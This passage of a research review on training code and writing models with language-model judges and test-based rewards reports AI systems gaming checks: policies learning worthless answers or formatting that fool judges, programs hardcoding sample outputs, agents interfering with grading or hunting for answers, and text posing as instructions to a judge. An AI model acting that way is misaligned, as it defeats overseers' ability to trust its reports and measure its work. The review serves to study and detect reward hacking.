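| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Weaker judge | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM alone was about as good as tests alone on these tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, training with it brought faster improvement at first but less later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in its scores. The weaker judge did by far the worst. Its training data differed in several ways, including size (5,000 attempts), so it is unclear which difference was responsible.

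All these success rates come from running tests on the agent's changes. The paper does not separately report how many changes left the software unable to run.

### Predicting which weakness training will find

A judge can have many weaknesses that a policy never exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin tried to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a policy would exploit first. They used mathematics problems with whole-number answers, so there was no generated code to run. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer and provided the only reward, while a separate rule-based checker recorded whether the answer was correct.

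The researchers studied 14 patterns of worthless answer that some judges had accepted in other work, including near-empty answers, unsupported claims of correctness and text written to look like instructions to the judge. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 responses in a training step to get the pattern's "exposure", the expected number of rewarded responses with that pattern per step.

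Suppose a policy produces one pattern in 2% of its responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. The pattern's exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 3.1. A second pattern appears in only 0.3% of responses, but the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so its exposure is about 0.7. Training should therefore reinforce the first pattern sooner, although the second fools the judge more reliably.

On its own, the policy produced any of the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and training without further intervention led to no exploitation within 300 steps. The researchers therefore mixed examples of the patterns into the policy's fine-tuning data in different amounts. In the main experiment, these examples made up about a quarter of the data.

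Exploitation then occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The pattern the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six, and the pattern the policy produced most often was exploited first in two. In six further runs, with two patterns mixed in at a combined 3% to 3.8%, the pattern with the higher exposure was again exploited first every time. In four runs where the researchers blocked one pattern by rule, the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first in three.

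A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited during training. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was made from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in one of three.

Exploitation also depended on problem difficulty. When the patterns were mixed in, it occurred in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of those to easy problems. Under GRPO, an accepted response therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

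Lyu and colleagues also tested a refined score,

p(f − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

where p is how often the policy produces the pattern, f is how often the judge accepts it, and q₀ is the judge's acceptance rate for all the policy's responses. The score is positive only when f exceeds q₀, so training reinforces a weakness only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's average answer. This score separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than exposure did.

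The same calculation could apply to code, but with different inputs. Faults such as unplayable videos are common from the start, so p is already large and the outcome depends on whether f exceeds q₀. Other weaknesses might also appear after the first. In several of the mathematics runs, a second pattern, which the judge accepted more often, later overtook the first.

### Judges that reason before scoring

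In their writing experiments, Liu and colleagues measured true performance with a larger "gold" judge, without running any code. With non-reasoning judges, the gold score fell, as described earlier, for all three policies and at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges only delayed the fall and raised the peak before it.

On the fixed test, a non-reasoning judge with a written list of criteria for each task scored 89.7 out of 100 for agreement with the gold judge, and a smaller reasoning judge scored 89.3. But only training with the non-reasoning judge lowered the gold score.

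Reasoning alone was not enough for high gold scores either. Some judges had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, without examples of the gold judge's reasoning. The smaller of these had an agreement of 85.1, close to the 85.9 of a judge of the same size trained on those examples, yet the gold scores of policies trained with it still fell in the same way. Results improved as judges reasoned longer, from about 43 tokens per verdict to about 200 to nearly 1,000.

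"Best" here means only the highest gold score, and the policies that reached it did so with the worthless answers described earlier. The researchers inspected 100 answers from one of these policies and found the same strategy in all of them. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against the strategy didn't help. It also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, where an 8-billion-parameter policy beat the comparison model about 90% of the time in creative writing.

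The policies improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their gold scores rose quickly. A developer who stopped at step 600 would have seen a mediocre policy and no sign of the strategy.

### Formatting that raised scores

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an unplanned case from a study of when models should decline to answer. Su trained four models with four mixtures of rewards, for 16 runs in all. In 12 of the runs, some or all of the reward came from GPT-4o, which compared answers to factual questions with reference answers. Again, there were no programs to run.

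In one run that stood out, a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on factual questions stayed near its starting level for about 400 steps. Its score on a separate set of questions then jumped from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps. Su checked the answers to a fixed sample of 150 of these questions before and after training. The share GPT-4o marked correct rose from 5.3% to 31.3%, but the share containing the reference answer fell from 8.0% to 6.7%, so the model had not become more knowledgeable. Su doesn't explain why the final score in this sample was so much lower than on the training curve.

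The change was in the presentation of the answers, which had become longer and gained headings, bullet points, bold text and sections of invented background. GPT-4o judged the answers five times and gave almost the same total each time, so the high score wasn't due to chance variation in its verdicts.

To test whether the formatting was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to add similar formatting to the other models' answers without changing their content. Those models' scores rose by 7 to 13 points. The test isn't quite conclusive, because GPT-4o may also have added correct facts, and the post doesn't report how many of the reformatted answers contained the reference answer. The model from the unusual run also gained 10 points on one set of questions but lost 4 on the other. It lost points on both sets when a newer model did the reformatting, while the other models gained 12 to 17.

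Su then replaced the judge's long instructions with a few lines asking only whether the two answers meant the same, and has not seen the problem since. This is weak evidence that the shorter instructions fixed it, because the original judge had failed in only one of 12 runs. Research on text-only judges of code could also easily miss a failure this rare if it relies on a single training run, as the animation experiment did.

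### People as judges of programs

An older experiment with people, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is meant to reflect people's ratings. One of its two tasks was to write Python programs for competition problems. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for their problem.

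Ten students then judged programs from before and after training, with ten minutes for each. They could write their own tests and run the code, so they were not text-only judges, and neither was the training reward. The experiment is relevant because it measured how the false acceptance rate changed when the policy changed, which few studies of code have done.

After the model was trained, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct hardly changed. The students' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems where both versions of the model had failed, the share of programs they wrongly accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The students spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

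The incorrect programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the students relied more on their own tests. In the cases Wen and colleagues examined, faulty programs from the trained model passed all of these tests (three to five), while faulty programs from the original model usually failed the first one. The researchers counted a program as correct if it passed the full set of tests, about 34 per problem, and did not report how many programs ran without crashing.

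In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later found serious faults in the setup. In the other task, answering questions about long stories, the software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the stories at all. After the researchers fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the apparent reward hacking disappeared.

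Chandna and colleagues found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit could have encouraged dense, unreadable code, because a program that ran over it would fail. The researchers did not repeat the programming experiment or the tests with people. The measured rise in false acceptances stands, but the token limit may have caused part of it.

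### What separates the successes from the failures

The successful judges of code were trained on large numbers of programs or code changes labelled by running tests. Such training isn't enough on its own, because AceCodeRM and the weaker judge in the agent experiment also learned from test results, and both did worse than tests alone. The quality of the labels also mattered. *CodeScaler* also trained a second reward model on results from weaker, machine-written tests. The policy trained with that model solved 11.6% of one set of contest problems, compared with 16.0% for the policy trained with the original model.

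The form of the answer probably matters too. *CodeScaler*'s first rule removes everything except the code, so persuasive text around a program never reaches the reward model, though comments inside the program still can. The judges in the mathematics and prose experiments read free text. None of the 14 patterns in the mathematics experiment put a final result in a box, as the correct format required, so a rule giving zero to any response without a boxed result would have blocked all of them in their original form.

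Whether the judge reasons doesn't explain the difference between the two groups. CodeScaler scores a program without writing out reasoning, while the most thorough reasoning judges in the prose experiment rewarded worthless answers. Training length could explain some of the difference. The longest CodeScaler run lasted 650 steps, and the strategy in the prose experiment spread rapidly only after 700 to 1,000. Steps aren't directly comparable between experiments, but a longer CodeScaler run might uncover a weakness.

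No experiment varied these factors one at a time across code and prose, so their relative importance is unknown. Coding tasks also differ from one another in ways that affect a text-only judge. Competition programs like those in DeepCoder read and print text, usually without special libraries, video encoders or output files. They have little or no equivalent of most of the stages at which the animation scripts failed, so a judge that reads code well has much less to guess.

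## A repeated evaluation in which most answers no longer parsed

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) describes a language-model judge that approved about 42,000 Python programs with invalid syntax, which should be the easiest kind of failure to catch. Fetanat found these programs while repeating an earlier evaluation of three models on 421 short exercises, 164 from HumanEval and 257 from MBPP.

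One of the three models was the base model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The other two were trained further from it with GRPO. The test-trained model had an execution-based reward, and the judge-trained model had a reward from a strong language-model judge.

Fetanat doesn't name the original study or cite a publication describing it. The replay's code release is called evorobust-replay-audit, so the original project may have been called EvoRobust. The replay used the original study's saved answers, code and trained models.

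In the first run, each model wrote 32 answers per problem. For the second, Fetanat had each model write 128 new answers per problem on different hardware, with the same sampling settings. The table shows the percentage of invalid answers, which either contained no code or contained code that Python's parser rejected.

| Model | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Test-trained | 0.42 | 63.04 |
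| Judge-trained | 0.42 | 66.90 |

Nearly all the new errors were of one kind. In 98.6% of the judge-trained model's invalid answers, a closing bracket had no opening partner or had one of the wrong type, as in this line:

```python
for i in range(1, len(numbers))):
```

The last bracket before the colon is extra, and it stops the program from running. The surrounding code in such answers looked plausible and was correctly indented. If a length limit had cut the answers off early, they would have had unclosed brackets, but only one of the 36,051 invalid answers looked like that.

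The damage was widespread but uneven. All 128 answers parsed on only 29 of the 421 problems, and none parsed on 105.

### How often the judge approved invalid code

The main judge in the replay was Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times the size of the three under test. It received the problem, a reference solution labelled as the gold answer, and the tested model's full response. Every program with an extra bracket therefore appeared in the same prompt as a program whose brackets matched. The judge had to reply with a single character, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, without reasoning first.

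The judge approved 60.56% of the judge-trained model's invalid answers and 83.35% of its valid ones. These rates fit the formula for expected reward, R = qs + (1 − q)f, if q stands for the share of answers that parse instead of the share that work. For the judge-trained model q is 33.10%, so

R = 0.3310 × 0.8335 + 0.6690 × 0.6056 ≈ 0.276 + 0.405 = 0.681

The measured approval rate over all the model's answers was 68.10%. It has to match the calculated rate because both come from the same verdicts, so the agreement doesn't test the theory. The term for invalid code contributed 40.5 of the 68.1 percentage points, which means about 59% of the answers the judge approved were invalid.

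The formula also shows why the score fell so little. Each percentage point drop in the share of valid answers lowers the approval rate by s − f, or about 0.23 points, so a fall from over 99% to 33% lowers it by only about 15 points. The base model, which gave almost no invalid answers, had an approval rate of 84.12%, 16 points higher than this model's.

A 16-point gap is still large enough to notice. A training reward is also an average over single answers, so the developer would have seen it fall if a policy had broken this way while training with this judge.

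Given the same prompt as the larger judge, a smaller judge, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, approved only half as much invalid code and approved valid code at nearly the same rate. It approved 30.4% of the judge-trained model's invalid answers and 81.6% of its valid ones. The smaller judge was the same model as the base model under test. Both judges belong to one model family, so the comparison can't show how judges from other families would have done.

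### How extra attempts hide the damage

The scores available from the first run are for Pass@32, which requires only one success in 32 attempts. Between the runs, the judge-trained model's score fell from 96.67% to 93.95% under the larger judge and from 96.0% to 80.0% under the smaller one.

Pass@k is calculated separately for each problem and then averaged. If c of n answers succeed, the estimate for that problem is

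1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose the judge approves just one of 128 answers. The problem then contributes 0.8% at one attempt, 25% at 32 attempts and 100% at 128 attempts, whatever the other 127 answers contain.

If a judge approves each invalid answer with probability 0.6, and its verdicts are independent, the chance that it rejects five in a row is 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01. A model that wrote only invalid code would therefore have a 99% chance of at least one approval in five attempts.

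The next table shows how three scorers rated the same answers from the second run, as percentages. In the middle two rows, an answer counts as a success only if the judge approved it and it parsed.

| Scorer | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Base | 84.12 | 96.10 | 97.15 |
| Judge | Judge-trained | 68.10 | 93.95 | 96.44 |
| Judge and syntax check | Base | 83.92 | 96.05 | 97.15 |
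| Judge and syntax check | Judge-trained | 27.59 | 58.74 | 66.51 |
| Tests | Base | 33.74 | 42.88 | 44.18 |
| Tests | Judge-trained | 11.42 | 24.73 | 28.27 |

At 128 attempts, the judge's scores for the two models differed by 0.71 percentage points, or three problems out of 421. The judge approved at least one answer from the judge-trained model on 406 problems. On 126 of these, every answer it approved was invalid. The 406 must include at least 90 of the 105 problems on which none of the model's answers parsed, since only the other 316 had any valid answer.

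Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that a base model often catches up with its trained version when both get the same number of attempts. This is consistent with training that mostly makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already produce. By the same reasoning, the narrowing gap in the judge's scores in the table suggests that the judge-trained model could still solve whatever the base model could, only less reliably. The test results contradict this, since the models were still 15.91 points apart at 128 attempts.

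Tu and colleagues recommend plotting scores against the number of attempts, k, instead of reporting the score at a single k. With this judge, such a plot would have made the damaged model look healthier as k increased. They also recommend using automatic checks where they exist and stress-testing judges otherwise.

Pass@k can hide harm even when tests score the answers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with deliberately corrupted test results. Each group of answers the model wrote to a problem had a 40% chance of having all its test results reversed. The model's best Pass@1 was 75.6%, compared with 81.4% for training with correct results, but its Pass@16 matched that of the uncorrupted runs.

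### Brackets added on purpose

Fetanat also deliberately damaged sound answers to see how the scorers would respond when the cause was known. The experiment began with 13,472 answers from the base model, 32 for each problem. Fetanat inserted one extra bracket into a growing share of them and had the larger judge assess them all again. The table shows Pass@32 percentages at three stages.

| Answers given a bracket | Answers that parse | Judge | Judge and syntax check | Tests |
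|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 42.8 |
| 59.6 | 39.9 | 96.0 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| 99.5 | 0 | 91.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, every answer had an added bracket except the 68 that were already invalid. None of the 13,472 programs could run, but the judge still approved at least one program for 387 of the 421 problems.

That result also shows that the judge's verdicts were not independent. It approved 60.2% of the answers with an added bracket. If the verdicts had been independent at that rate, the chance of 32 rejections in a row would have been less than one in a trillion, and Pass@32 would have been practically 100%. But the judge rejected all 32 answers on 34 problems. The 32 attempts gave the same chance of at least one approval as slightly fewer than three independent attempts would have.

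One likely reason is that a model's answers to the same problem resemble each other, so a judge that rejects one tends to reject the rest. Some problems are also harder than others, and the base model's answers to those may have had faults besides the bracket. The 99% figure for five attempts is therefore too high for this judge. The real figure can't be above 91.9%, the figure for 32 attempts, because five attempts can't do better than 32. But when the judge approves most invalid code, a few effectively independent chances are enough to push a score above 90%.

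The middle row shows that the other two scores can barely change even when most answers are invalid. About 60% of the answers had a surplus bracket, but the tests' Pass@32 fell by only 1.7 points and the judge's score with the syntax check by 1.2. Because the brackets were added to answers at random, a typical problem still had about 13 of its 32 answers intact, and one good answer is enough. In the replay, most problems had invalid answers, but the share varied widely, and a quarter of the problems had no valid answer left. That helps explain why these two scores fell so much more there.

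Adding a syntax check to Pass@k is therefore not enough to reveal this kind of damage. Fetanat recommends accompanying any judge's score with the share of all answers that parse, and comparing that share between runs. In the middle row it was 39.9%, down from 99.5%.

The check requires neither tests nor a sandbox, but it has to be run on the code alone. When Fetanat parsed the judge-trained model's whole responses, including the markers around each block of code, only 0.04% passed, compared with 33.10% for the code alone.

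In this incident, an alarm threshold anywhere from 1% to 50% invalid answers would have separated the damaged models from the sound ones. Fetanat did not test how often harmless changes in the setup would trigger it. Other simple measures were less informative. Parse failures distinguished the judge-trained model's answers from the base model's with a score of 83%, where 50% means no separation, and answer length scored 67%.

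### Why the models broke

The cause of the damage is unknown, but the evidence is against the explanation that the policy learned from a lenient judge that syntax doesn't matter.

Both trained models wrote sound code in the first evaluation after training. In the repeat, the test-trained model failed in almost the same way as the judge-trained one, with bracket errors in 98.4% of its invalid answers. Its reward came from running its programs, so a program with an extra bracket could not have received any.

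The judge's verdicts also support this. In the test with inserted brackets, it approved 84.1% of the answers before the change and 60.2% of the same answers afterwards. It overlooked the bracket in most cases, but the bracket still lowered its approval rate. GRPO with this judge would therefore have discouraged surplus brackets, though less strongly than a syntax check would.

Plesner and colleagues also trained a policy on MBPP with text-only judges, which read the program and its tests and predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's average test score was 48.7% before training. It peaked at 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0% when the tests were run. Each judge was used in only one run, and the judges saw the tests, whereas Fetanat's saw a reference solution. The results show at least that a policy can learn to write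 working short Python programs despite its judge's mistakes.

A fault that arose after training would explain why both trained models failed together. Fetanat lists several possible causes, including corrupted model files, a changed chat template (the fixed text placed around each prompt), and differences in the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens. The base model came from a public source and the trained models from local folders, so an error in loading local files could have affected only the trained models.

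Too few records survive to choose between these explanations. The first run's records don't include the tokenizer, the template or the settings that determine when a model stops. There are also no checksums (short codes calculated from a file that change if the file does) for the trained models, so Fetanat couldn't confirm that the two runs used the same models.

Another weakness of the comparison between runs is that the judge scored the second set of answers separately, so its behaviour may have changed too. The 95% interval for the judge-trained model's loss of 2.73 points at Pass@32 runs from 0.07 to 5.38 points. Comparisons within the second run don't depend on the judge behaving the same way in both runs, but they assume that each saved verdict belongs to the answer it is filed with. Fetanat checked this only for the base model, where 1,276 of 1,280 verdicts were the same when repeated.

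Mixed-up verdicts would have made the judge's approval rates for valid and invalid code look more alike than they were. This probably didn't happen much, because the fresh verdicts in the bracket test gave nearly the same two rates. Other researchers can't check this directly, since the public release contains summary tables and code but not the answers or the trained models.

### Correct programs with the wrong name

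The low test scores need a separate explanation, because even the undamaged base model passed only 44.18% of problems in 128 attempts. Each MBPP problem has a description and three tests that call the function by a particular name. The prompts in this evaluation didn't give that name, which partly explains the low scores. If a description asks for the items that two lists share, and the tests call `similar_elements`, a correct function called `common_items` fails all three.

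Fetanat measured the effect by adding the names to the prompts and having the base model write new answers. The model's Pass@128 on the MBPP problems rose from 12.45% to 79.38%.

The base model's 44.18% on the tests corresponds to 186 of 421 problems, 32 from MBPP and 154 from HumanEval. With the names supplied, the MBPP figure would be 204 and the total would be 358, or 85%. The judge scored the base model at 97.15%, so about 41 of the 53 points between the judge and the tests would disappear. On those problems, the judge was probably right to approve functions that failed the tests.

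Fetanat reports no such run for the trained models. The judge-trained model's 28.27% probably understates how many problems it had solved, and the 68-point gap between that figure and the judge's 96.44% does not measure false acceptance. The missing names don't affect the syntax results, because a program with an extra bracket fails whatever its function is called.

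## Rewards that run the code, and how they fail

Fetanat used a syntax check to find broken programs after a judge had scored them. Developers can also build such a check into the reward by multiplying the judge's score J by a number g:

R = g × J

Here g is 1 if the program passes the check and 0 if it fails. The simplest check is a parser, which needs no tests, libraries or sandbox.

A parser check becomes less useful as a model's syntax improves. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) tested three older code models on competition problems. DeepSeek-6.7B wrote valid Python for 83.4% of the problems and passed all the tests on 14.3%, so a parser would have stopped only about 19% of its failures. StarCoder2-7B wrote valid Python for 20.2% and passed on 1.3%, so a parser would have stopped about 81%. A parser check also never stops a program that parses and then crashes, such as one that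 imports a missing library.

### A gate that requires a screenshot

An execution gate replaces the parser with an actual run. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReLook*, used one to train models that write web pages. Their system opens each page in a sandboxed browser and takes three screenshots, one after loading and two more at one-second intervals. A vision-language model then scores the page from the request, the code and the screenshots. The reward is

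R = V × L if every screenshot is valid, and 0 otherwise

where V is the visual score and L is a length factor. L is 1 for answers of up to 12,000 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 14,000.

The gate matters because the judge also receives the code. Without the gate, the judge could give a good score to plausible-looking code even if the page failed to render, much as a text-only judge would.

Li and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time and tested a 7-billion-parameter policy on 300 web tasks. A different vision-language model scored the results out of 100, and each figure is an average of three runs.

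| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 21.59 |
| Visual reward | 24.89 |
| Visual reward and gate | 25.84 |
| Visual reward, gate and a rule about revisions | 27.88 |

The gate added about one point. Some or all of that gain may come from more pages rendering, because the final test also gave 0 to any page without a valid screenshot. The share of pages that rendered rose from about 40% to 80% during training, but the paper doesn't report this share for a run without the gate. The policy's prompts also included an instruction to write code that a browser could display.

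Better-looking pages did not always work better. On a separate set of web tasks with unit tests, training with the visual reward alone lowered this policy's pass rate from 65.00% to 63.25% but raised another policy's from 57.50% to 61.75%. The full method raised both pass rates, to 67.50% and 63.75%.

A page with a button that does nothing can pass the gate, because a broken button looks the same as a working one in a screenshot. The judge has to find that fault by reading the code. The gate can also reject a good page. For example, the sandbox blocks pop-up dialogs, so a page that uses one to ask for the visitor's name might fail there but work in an ordinary browser.

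Li and colleagues made the third addition in the table after a case of reward hacking that no gate would have prevented. The policy could revise a page several times, and they first penalised revisions that made it worse. The policy avoided the penalty by revising less often. They then replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps a revision only if it scores higher than every earlier version.

### Credit for getting partway

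GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every program fails the gate. Partial credit avoids this by rewarding each program for how far it gets, as AgentFly's staged reward does. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used partial credit to train Qwen3-32B to rewrite slow programs in six languages so that they run faster. Sijwali and Saha used a different partial-credit scale for Python competition problems.

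| How far the program gets | RLPF | SecureCodeRL |
|---|---|---|
| The answer contains no program | −0.05 | 0 |
| It does not compile or parse | 0 | 0 |
| It fails while running | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| It runs but fails every test | 0.10 | 0.4, or 0.6 if it prints anything |
| It passes k of T tests | 0.10 | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |
| It passes every test | 0.15 to 1.26 | 1 |

In RLPF, the reward for a correct program depends on its speed. Let T₀ be the running time of the original program, T₁ that of an expert's version and T that of the new program. The main part of the reward is the share of the possible improvement that the new program achieves, limited to between 0 and 1:

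E = (T₀ − T) / (T₀ − T₁)

A program earns a further 0.16 for beating the original and 0.10 for matching the expert. If the original takes 10 seconds, the expert's version takes 2 seconds and the new program takes 4 seconds, then E = 6/8 = 0.75 and the reward is 0.91. Every correct program earns at least 0.15, so a slow correct program always earns more than a wrong one.

As with AgentFly's reward, GRPO magnifies the small rewards for failed programs. If two of eight programs run with the wrong output and six don't compile, the two wrong programs get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if each had earned 1 rather than 0.10. If one of the other six had been correct and earned 0.91, the two wrong programs would have had an advantage of about −0.13. Partial credit therefore reinforces wrong programs mainly when the group has no better program.

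Jing and colleagues trained the model once with each of several rewards and tested it on 306 new tasks.

| Reward | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| No training | 11.1% |
| Full reward | 54.6% |
| Without credit for failed programs | 39.5% |
| Without the bonus for beating the original | 40.5% |
| Without the bonus for matching the expert | 39.9% |
| Running time only | 37.9% |
| Pass or fail only | 50.0% |

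Removing partial credit lowered performance by 15 percentage points, but two other results weaken the case that partial credit itself helps. Removing either speed bonus lowered performance almost as much, although those bonuses only affect programs that are already correct. The plain pass-or-fail reward, which also gives no partial credit, did much better than the full reward with partial credit removed. With one run per reward, some of these differences may be due to chance.

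The pass-or-fail policy also had fewer programs that failed to compile or run, 60 against 90 for the full reward. The same paper elsewhere gives the full reward's figure as 139, so the exact gap is uncertain. Either way, the policy that got partial credit for compiling had more of these failures. The full reward had a clearer benefit for speed, with about 85% of its correct programs running faster than the original, compared with 63% for pass or fail.

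*SecureCodeRL* shows why partial credit is attractive and how it could go wrong. About 25% of the failures in Sijwali and Saha's benchmark were programs that produced no output, some of which had computed a value but never printed it. A pass-or-fail reward gives that small mistake the same score as a syntax error. But on their partial-credit scale, a program consisting only of `print(0)` gets 0.6 without solving anything, and solving the whole problem adds only 0.4.

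Their total reward adds a security score to this functional score:

R = 0.6F + 0.4S

F is the score from the table, and S comes from Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for risky patterns without running it. In their evaluation, every answer counted as secure, including those that did not parse. A program that could not run therefore scored 0.4 out of 1. Multiplying the scores, as Li and colleagues do with theirs, would have given it 0.

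The evaluation was a pilot with 20 prompts. The best trained version wrote valid Python for 12 of them, up from 9 before reinforcement learning, and one of its programs passed at least one test. Two other trained versions wrote only 3 and 5 valid programs. The reported average rewards, 0.40 and 0.41, are lower than the scale allows for that many valid programs, so the evaluation probably used a different formula. Sijwali and Saha did not compare partial credit with a pass-or-fail reward.

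### Combining tests with a judge

Tests often can't separate the last few candidates, and a judge can. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, combined the two to choose among finished fixes for faults in real software. Their score for a fix is

score = t + j

where t is the number of tests it passes, out of those a model has written for that fault, and j is a judge's estimate between 0 and 1 that the fix is correct. Because t is a whole number, j mostly settles ties. The system also discards fixes that the judge ranks low, and it sets t to 0 for any fix that does worse than the others on the project's existing tests.

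An agent made 26 attempts to fix each of the 500 faults in SWE-bench Verified. Choosing among the attempts by tests alone solved 43.7% of the faults, choosing by the judge alone solved 42.8%, and using both solved 51.0%. At least one attempt was correct for 64.4% of the faults, so using both still missed an available correct fix for about 13% of all 500.

The tests and the judge had different weaknesses. For most faults, fewer than a fifth of the tests distinguished the best correct fixes from the best incorrect ones. The judge relied partly on a record of the agent's work, including the agent's comments. When Jain and colleagues trained a judge on the final fix alone, its success rate fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one failed attempt, the original judge's attention concentrated on passages where the agent said the fix worked. A policy trained on the combined score could gain from writing such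 passages whenever the tests ended in a tie.

This was a selection experiment, so it doesn't show what would happen in training. SWE-RM used a similar combination as a training reward and gained 3 points over a reward based on tests alone.

### Judges that write and run tests

A second model wrote the tests in *R2E-Gym*. It was in effect a judge that could explore the project, run code and adjust its tests according to the results. By contrast, when Moon and colleagues asked Gemini to invent test cases, it had to predict the results without running the code.

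Using the combined score solved 51.0% of the faults when the test writer could explore the project, and 48.8% with tests from an existing method that wrote them without exploring it. Writing more tests was also a better use of effort than making more attempts at the fix. Going from 16 attempts to 21 raised the success rate from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more rounds of test writing raised it to 49.3%.

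But the tests a judge writes can themselves be faulty. Many of the tests passed even on the unrepaired software, so they had not reproduced the fault. Many others failed on the correct fix, mostly because the test itself had a bug or crashed. Some tests, which Jain and colleagues call toxic, passed wrong fixes and failed correct ones. These were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests for some faults. Discarding the fixes that the reading judge ranked low probably reduced the effect of bad tests, since the success rate fell to 49.8% without that step.

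A judge that writes tests also has to interpret the task first. If it misreads the request, it can write a test that runs without errors but enforces the wrong behaviour.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

Tests written by people have gaps as well. A program that gives the wrong answer on 2% of possible inputs has a 67% chance of passing 20 randomly chosen tests (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67) and a 13% chance of passing 100. If it passes, it earns the same reward as a program that is always right.

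*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for mathematics and code, reports that test accuracy dropped suddenly when weak tests rewarded wrong programs. But in the run with leaky tests described earlier, the share of accepted programs that were wrong did not grow. The difference may depend on whether the policy finds a kind of wrong program that the tests reliably accept.

One such kind is hardcoding the few sample inputs and outputs that usually come with a programming problem. In *X-Coder* (2026), 60 of 700 answers hardcoded the samples, and 59 of those failed the hidden tests, so they did not earn the full reward. With a reward based only on the samples, they would have passed without solving the problems.

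### Agents that go around the tests

A program can affect a text-only judge's score only through the text the judge reads. An execution-based reward runs the program, sometimes on the same machine as the tests. Software agents have more freedom, because they can run commands and edit files before anyone scores their work. Some agents use this freedom to interfere with the grading or look for the answer.

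Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier models hard programming problems they had not seen, in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this in training environments where the answer was available. That is plausible, but we can't directly determine what training rewarded from the behaviour of finished models.

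Instructions and examples also have a large effect on how often agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. None of these agents was being trained during the experiments, so the results measure specification gaming and not what a reward would reinforce.

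Such cases are hard to count because a successful cheat and an honest solution can get the same score. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described two ways of looking for cheating by OpenAI's o3. On some tasks, the researchers inspected unusually high scores. Where they found cheating, they read every run and found many more attempts, most of which had failed and so did not show up in the scores. On other tasks, a second model read o3's output and flagged suspicious cases. Both methods raised many false alarms.

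Newer models still struggle to find cheating by reading. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test by Meta researchers that used 169 records of research agents at work. The cheating was genuine in 41 records, and the researchers had inserted it in the other 128. A typical record was over a million characters long and had one cheating command among hundreds. The best model, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100 for locating those commands, and all but one of the others scored below 53.

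*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants weaknesses in its tasks and automatically records when an agent uses one, so no reader is needed. This makes the count more reliable, but it covers only the planted weaknesses.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, several news outlets reported large differences between models in how often their agents cheat. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Each figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for several more of the 20 models tested.

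| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
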